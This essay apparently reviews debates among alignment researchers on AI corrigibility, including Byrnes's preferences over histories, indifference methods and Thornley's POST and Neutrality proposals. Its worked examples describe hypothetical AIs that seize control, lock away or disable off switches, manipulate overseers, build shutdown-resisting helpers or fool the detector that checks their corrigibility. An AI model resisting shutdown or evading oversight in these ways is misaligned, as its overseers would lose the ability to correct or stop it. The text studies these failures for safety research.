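| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Control means "people end up in control" | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
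| Control means "people remain in control" | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

Under "end up", the AI chooses Plan A, and a larger weight on control would not change this, because both plans get the full amount for control. Under "remain", it chooses Plan B if the weight is more than 4.

One commenter thought the sketch was still consequentialist, since both concepts are about the future. Simon Skade likewise asked why "the human remains in control" isn't simply a preference that the human be in control at every future time. In the ordinary sense of "future", it is. Byrnes's narrower sense covers preferences about several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000. But an AI that cared about human control only in those two years could still choose Plan A, provided it gave control back before 3000. A preference for the human to remain in control rules out Plan A, whether or not we call that preference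 consequentialist.

Skade's other questions, in the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, were harder to answer. He asked how the AI would combine the two scores, and whether a weight on helpfulness or control that was large enough for safety would leave the AI useless. In the example, a plan that seizes control and makes 12 paperclips would beat Plan B by 12 to 11. A higher weight would only raise the number of paperclips needed to beat it. Giving control absolute priority would solve this, but then the AI would have to reject any plan that put people's control at even slightly more risk than some alternative, and it might do nothing at all.

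A plan can also match a concept more or less closely. Suppose that, starting from Plan B, each tenth of people's control that the AI takes lets it make one more paperclip. Each step adds 1 to the score for the paperclip and subtracts 0.5 for the lost control, so the AI continues until people have no control and the score is 16. If each tenth allowed only 0.4 more paperclips, the AI would take no control. Skade worried about this sort of process, in which actions that don't seem too unhelpful individually eventually disempower people.

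Byrnes replied that Skade was reading the post as a plan that would work, when he had written it to rebut an argument that this line of research is doomed. Someone can refute a supposed proof that a strategy will never settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, without being able to settle the hypothesis themselves. Byrnes describes the post's claim fairly, and the example of Plans A and B is enough to support that claim. But the sketch therefore gives no positive reason to expect success, and Byrnes said he had become somewhat more sceptical of the research direction over the previous two years.

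### Earlier proposals already used histories

A commenter checked earlier papers and found that researchers had not been looking for a corrigible utility function over future states. Byrnes had originally written as though they were. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility* defines its utility function over triples of an action, an observation and another action, which are complete histories because the scenario has only three steps. A paper on the "indifference" method defines rewards over histories, and one on interrupting AIs gives a reward at every step. The commenter suggested that preferences over future states were a simplification for thought experiments and had never limited the research.

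Byrnes thanked the commenter and corrected the post. He still suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't pictured an impure consequentialist that was only modestly less powerful than a pure one.

Stuart Armstrong developed indifference, which uses the wider domain to compensate the AI, in utility, for whatever it expects to lose by being switched off. In the Friday example, people stop an AI that expected ten paperclips and leave it with four, so the AI counts the result as ten. If it had expected twelve, it would count twelve. The designers no longer have to guess the right bonus, because it changes with the AI's forecast.

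No utility function over Friday's paperclips could do this, because a Friday with four paperclips is worth 10 if people switched the AI off and 4 if its machine jammed.

But an AI that is indifferent to whether people switch it off has no reason to keep the switch working, so it wouldn't repair a broken one. Byrnes mentions this as the main flaw of the method. Thornley adds that agents built to Armstrong's design, or to a later one by Koen Holtman, act as if they were certain that nobody would ever shut them down. They will therefore start long projects even when they will almost certainly be off before the projects produce any benefit.

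People in the thread drew different lessons from this work. A commenter who had written papers on indifference thought the problem of making it work was mostly solved, and complained that a school of thought on the forum rejects any method that isn't perfectly reliable. Skade thought the institute had tried harder and more concretely than Byrnes, so its failure was significant evidence that corrigibility is difficult. Byrnes answered that the institute was looking for formulas, whereas he wants an AI to use learned, fuzzy concepts that nobody knows how to formalise.

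Byrnes's answer only partly rebuts Skade's evidence. If researchers can't say precisely what they want even in a three-step world, they will also struggle to check whether an AI has learned the right concept. And some of the failed formulas already covered histories, so widening the domain can't be enough.

### What would have happened

One of the first commenters on the post argued that even preferences about whole histories are too narrow. People want it to be true that the AI *would* stop if they chose to stop it, but they don't especially want the history to include a moment when they switch it off.

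Byrnes tried to express this as a ranking of histories. The best history is one where he doesn't press the switch, the next best is one where he presses it and the AI stops, and the worst is one where he presses it and the AI carries on. If an AI values these at 10, 5 and 0, it has a reason to prevent him from pressing, by argument or by force, because it values the first history 5 more than the second. If the second history were ranked first instead, the AI would have a reason to make him press. The commenter said that such preferences are for the pressing and the stopping to coincide, whereas people probably want their attempt to press the switch to cause the AI to stop.

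The designers could score the two acceptable histories equally, at 5 each, and leave the third at 0. The AI then gains nothing by persuading anyone either way. But it could still lock the switch in a cupboard. Nobody would press it, so the AI would get its 5, and if locking the cupboard brings any other benefit, such as fewer interruptions, the AI will do it. The designers could give lower scores to histories that contain a locked cupboard, but they would also have to think of flattery, distraction and every other way of keeping people from the switch.

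Suppose one AI stops if anyone presses the switch, and another carries on regardless. If nobody presses it, and we leave out what is inside the AIs, both produce the same history. Any scoring of policies that depends only on the resulting history, u(π) = v(d(π)), must therefore give them the same score, even though only the first is corrigible. They differ as the two Anas do, one of whom would have taken the ladder even if her neighbour had refused.

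Uncertainty helps to some extent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will press the switch, the AI that stops can expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 5 = 5, and the AI that carries on can expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95. An agent choosing between the two policies would give up as much as 0.05 to be the one that stops. But this incentive shrinks as the agent becomes surer that nobody will press the switch, and it can make itself surer by shutting the switch in a cupboard.

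Byrnes suggested scoring each history from a God's-eye view on whether the AI is being corrigible. Histories in which the AI disables the switch or manipulates people would score badly. The score could also depend on the goal of the AI's algorithm, which would distinguish the two AIs because their programs differ. The commenter accepted that this would achieve corrigibility with preferences over histories, but said it would also bring back the self-reference problem from tit-for-tat, in which an AI that searches for the best program to be is no longer that program.

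Byrnes wavered on whether this objection was right, then said that the concept he had in mind would in any case involve causality, counterfactuals and self-reference. So he and the commenter wanted much the same thing. The two AIs share a *history* of outward events but belong to different *worlds*. Preferences about worlds are useful here because they can distinguish between the two AIs, though nobody in the thread had a utility function that did so.

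Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has tried to formalise corrigibility in terms of people's empowerment. One of his main ideas is that the AI's preferences should be about whether it consistently kept up a certain kind of relationship with the person it serves, rather than about whether anyone pushes the button. That is a preference about a history, and it avoids rewarding either kind of press. Skade, who was asking Byrnes for concreteness, recommended Harms's attempt as an example, though he wasn't sure it was right. Part of the difficulty seems to remain, because if the AI has never received an unwelcome order, its history won't show whether it would obey one.

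### Whose concept of control?

Another commenter thought the main problem was how to specify corrigibility at all, and that the debate about states and histories missed it. If designers reward an AI whenever some recogniser classifies it as corrigible, the part of the AI that makes effective plans will look for plans that also fool the recogniser.

The commenter gave the example of a board-game program that can't make an illegal move. It seems to care about following the rules as well as winning only because its programmers left illegal moves out of its options. Nobody could exclude every way of undermining people's control from an AI's options, because more sophisticated plans contain more sophisticated ways of doing it.

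Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest and refuses a machine that would make her believe she had done so. She judges her plans, as she understands them, by a concept in her own head, and is not trying to satisfy a detector outside it. An AI that had the concept of people remaining in control, and wanted that to continue, would judge its plans in the same way.

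He then described what can still go wrong when Sally and her colleague Ahmed both want to save the rainforest. One could ask whether it would be saved if someone moved every tree and animal to another planet where they thrived, or if someone razed it but ran a simulation of every atom. Given twenty questions like these, Sally and Ahmed will answer some differently, and either might one day do something that the other strongly opposes. Each would think the other was exploiting a flaw in their concept of saving the rainforest.

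An AI and its overseers could disagree in the same way about whether "the humans remain in control". Suppose people follow the AI's excellent advice so consistently that they stop making decisions. The AI might sincerely judge that they are still in control because they could ignore the advice, but some of them would disagree. Byrnes has a good reply to the charge that the AI would want to fool its recogniser, but an AI that honestly applies a slightly wrong concept could produce much the same result.

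He calls this a very important, hard and open question. He tentatively suggests that the AI could notice when some of the associations that make up a concept start to hold without the others, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person. Suppose a strange plan makes 9 paperclips and matches "remain in control" to a degree of 0.8. It scores 9 + 4 = 13 and beats Plan B. If the AI subtracts 3 for strangeness, the plan scores 10 and loses. This only works if the AI finds the plan strange, and a person who has slowly stopped making decisions may not look strange to it.

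Byrnes also wouldn't bet his life that remaining in control is exactly the right concept. He suggests combining it with others, such as "I'm being helpful" and "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended". Skade thought it sounded dangerous for the AI to refine the definition itself. To improve its notion of corrigibility, an imperfectly corrigible AI would have to think at length about how that notion might break, and those thoughts could break the notion it already had. But he allowed that the process might correct itself.

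One could avoid these problems by building an AI with no preferences about the future. A commenter argued that corrigibility is almost automatic for a "stateless" system, which computes an answer from its input and has no outside world to optimise. Byrnes doesn't think such systems would be powerful enough. He expects that somebody will eventually build a dangerous consequentialist AI, and before then he wants a safe AI that can invent technologies or do original alignment research. He believes an AI would have to set and pursue its own subgoals to do that.

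### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley avoids the concept of control in a different way. He would like AIs that want what we want or, failing that, AIs that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. But both depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an AI counts as resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not by satisfying them. As a backup, he wants a condition simple enough for training to instil even when it fails to instil the other two.

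The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent is shut down. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here means only a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks that option when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. In Thornley's example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. These preferences can't be represented by giving each flavour a number, because pistachio's number would have to equal the numbers for both kinds of mint, which differ.

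On Thornley's account, an AI can care only about paperclips and still accept shutdown, if it has no preference between a long run with many paperclips and a short run with few. Such preferences are incomplete, and the theorems that make the shutdown problem look so hard assume complete ones. Thornley, unlike Byrnes, therefore attributes the difficulty to complete preferences.

To get from POST to accepting shutdown, Thornley needs several more steps.

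- Real agents choose between gambles, because they never know for certain when people will shut them down. With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between gambles that give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths.
- If an agent lacks a preference between several things, it won't pay to make one of them more likely than another. A customer who doesn't mind which flavour a spinning wheel gives her won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the wheel.
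- It follows that the agent won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
- Resisting shutdown nearly always costs something, since the agent could have spent the time, energy or computing power on what it values. So the agent doesn't resist.

His example is an AI that cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
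|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

Allowing shutdown gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and resisting gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time. It allows shutdown because doing so is better by one paperclip in each column.

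For most purposes this would be poor reasoning. In a case that Thornley takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you hadn't paid. You should still pay, because paying makes the intact windscreen much more likely. But that is true only if you would rather pay $10 and keep the windscreen than save the $10 and lose it. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference for running longer, so the reasoning isn't a mistake by its own standards.

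Although the agent makes some choices at random, it does not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then change that probability. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore always have the same possible lengths, so Neutrality applies.

### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

A useful agent has to do more than refrain from resisting. With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger result called Neutrality+. Let X_l be what an option X offers if the agent runs for l steps, and let u_l be the utility function for runs of that length. An expected utility maximiser ranks options by

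Σ P(l | X) × u_l(X_l),

where the sum covers the possible lengths. A neutral+ agent ranks them by

Σ u_l(X_l).

When choosing, the agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time before shutdown. Thornley compares this to how you might behave if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would see no point in trying to live longer, but you would still save money.

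Suppose an agent is raising money for its user. It can add $1 to the user's account now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 at the second step if it is still running. The agent sums the amount raised if it is shut down after the first step and the amount raised if it runs for both. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first option and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so it chooses the second. It can also take care of itself in ways unrelated to shutdown. For example, a robot still has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic if its shutdown signal will arrive at the same time whether or not a car hits it.

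Designers can choose how much each length counts by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles. If they expected to shut the agent down early, they could give long runs little weight. But the weights presumably stay fixed after training. If people then announce that they are 99 per cent certain to shut the agent down after the first step, the sums are still 2 and 3, and the agent still invests. The user can then expect only $0.03, instead of the $1 the other option would have brought in.

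Thornley discusses a more serious drawback. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make another $100 either way if it is still running at the second step. The chance that it will still be running is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing brings in $3. But a neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down before the second step.

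He replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down afterwards, so they can retrain it to dislike theft and try again as many times as they need. On his proposal, only POST has to be right on the first critical attempt. This is an advantage over schemes in which all of the AI's values must be right the first time. It is less reassuring if the reckless act is one that shutting down the agent can't undo, such as releasing a virus.

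The proposal also depends on training. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and keeps it from observing or remembering its earlier choices, so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. He and his co-authors found that this worked well for some simple reinforcement learning agents. The result is encouraging, but those agents are far less capable than ones that could copy themselves to another server, so it doesn't show that the method would scale.

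### When resisting brings good news

Neutrality gives no protection when resisting shutdown involves no sacrifice in the required sense. A paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley thinks putting several switches in different places would deal with such accidents. The agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown. It can make neutral helpers by copying itself, and Thornley expects that making capable helpers without neutrality would take a training process that people could notice.

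Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a less obvious case. Suppose that if the agent resists and is still running at the second step, it learns that it is more powerful than it had thought, and so can expect to make ten paperclips then instead of two. Resisting now yields one fewer paperclip if the run is short and seven more if it is long. Neutrality alone doesn't settle whether the agent resists. Under Neutrality+, with both lengths counting equally, resisting totals 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown totals 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists.

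Thornley gives several reasons not to worry much. If the agent allows shutdown and is still running, that is good news too, because it suggests that people will let it pursue its goals. And surviving after hardly resisting would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a great struggle. So the agent should put very little effort into resisting, which in his example raises its chance of continuing to run only from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. This second argument requires that the agent be able to resist weakly. It doesn't help where the only way to resist is a single decisive act, such as cutting a cable.

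Soares and colleagues described a related problem in 2015, which is that an agent may "manage the news". In a version of Thornley's example, an agent has made $2 for its user by the time people might shut it down. A coin is then tossed. On heads, the agent will run for one more step and make nothing. On tails, there is an 80 per cent chance that people will shut it down, and otherwise it will make $3 in that step. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on tails, reducing the chance of shutdown to 20 per cent.

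If people shut the agent down early, it has made $2 with or without the robot. Among the long runs, the robot changes the mixture of heads and tails:

| | Probability of a long run after heads | Probability of a long run after tails | Average total in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ $3.33 |

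A neutral agent builds the robot if doing so requires no sacrifice. It then has a machine that resists shutdown, even though the agent gave up nothing to live longer.

Thornley points out that the agent must be able to commit itself before it sees how the coin lands. Afterwards, resisting would only leave the agent worse off, so it wouldn't resist. Building robots also takes resources, and if it takes too many, the agent won't build them.

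The same feature makes neutral agents violate independence, the rule that Hammond derived for agents who consider only what can still happen. A neutral agent may prefer X to Y but prefer an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z. Such an agent can be open to exploitation, which might give it a reason to change its preferences. Thornley thinks changing them would usually be difficult, take substantial resources and be easy to notice. He adds that a neutral agent free to rewrite itself could hardly do better than to shut down at once unless it got the very best news, because its long runs would then all be excellent and it wouldn't care that they were rare.

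### How much a POST-agent must know about the past

Thornley's paperclip maker would accept shutdown with preferences that are almost entirely about final states. Among runs of the same length, it can care only about how many paperclips exist at the end. But POST as a whole can't be a ranking of those final states, because the agent prefers ten paperclips to five when both runs have the same length and lacks a preference when the lengths differ. A function or ranking based only on the paperclip counts can't do both. Either the preferences cover histories, or the final state must record when people shut the agent down.

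The past also matters when an agent's incomplete preferences could lead it into bad trades. Someone with mint chocolate chip ice cream might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which she likes less than what she started with. She can avoid this by remembering the first flavour and refusing the last swap. Some philosophers consider it irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that designers need only know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it clearly can.

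Byrnes's and Thornley's sketches could also support each other. Thornley thinks that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would help, by giving the agent a reason not to resist in more situations. In Byrnes's example, a plan with 12 paperclips was enough to outweigh a weight of 5 on people remaining in control. For a neutral agent, a weight of 0.1 would be enough to prevent resistance whenever resisting and allowing shutdown led to the same number of paperclips for each length of run, no matter how much longer resisting would let it run. It would not be enough in Tarsney and Greenblatt's case, where the agent expects seven more paperclips from a long run if it resists.
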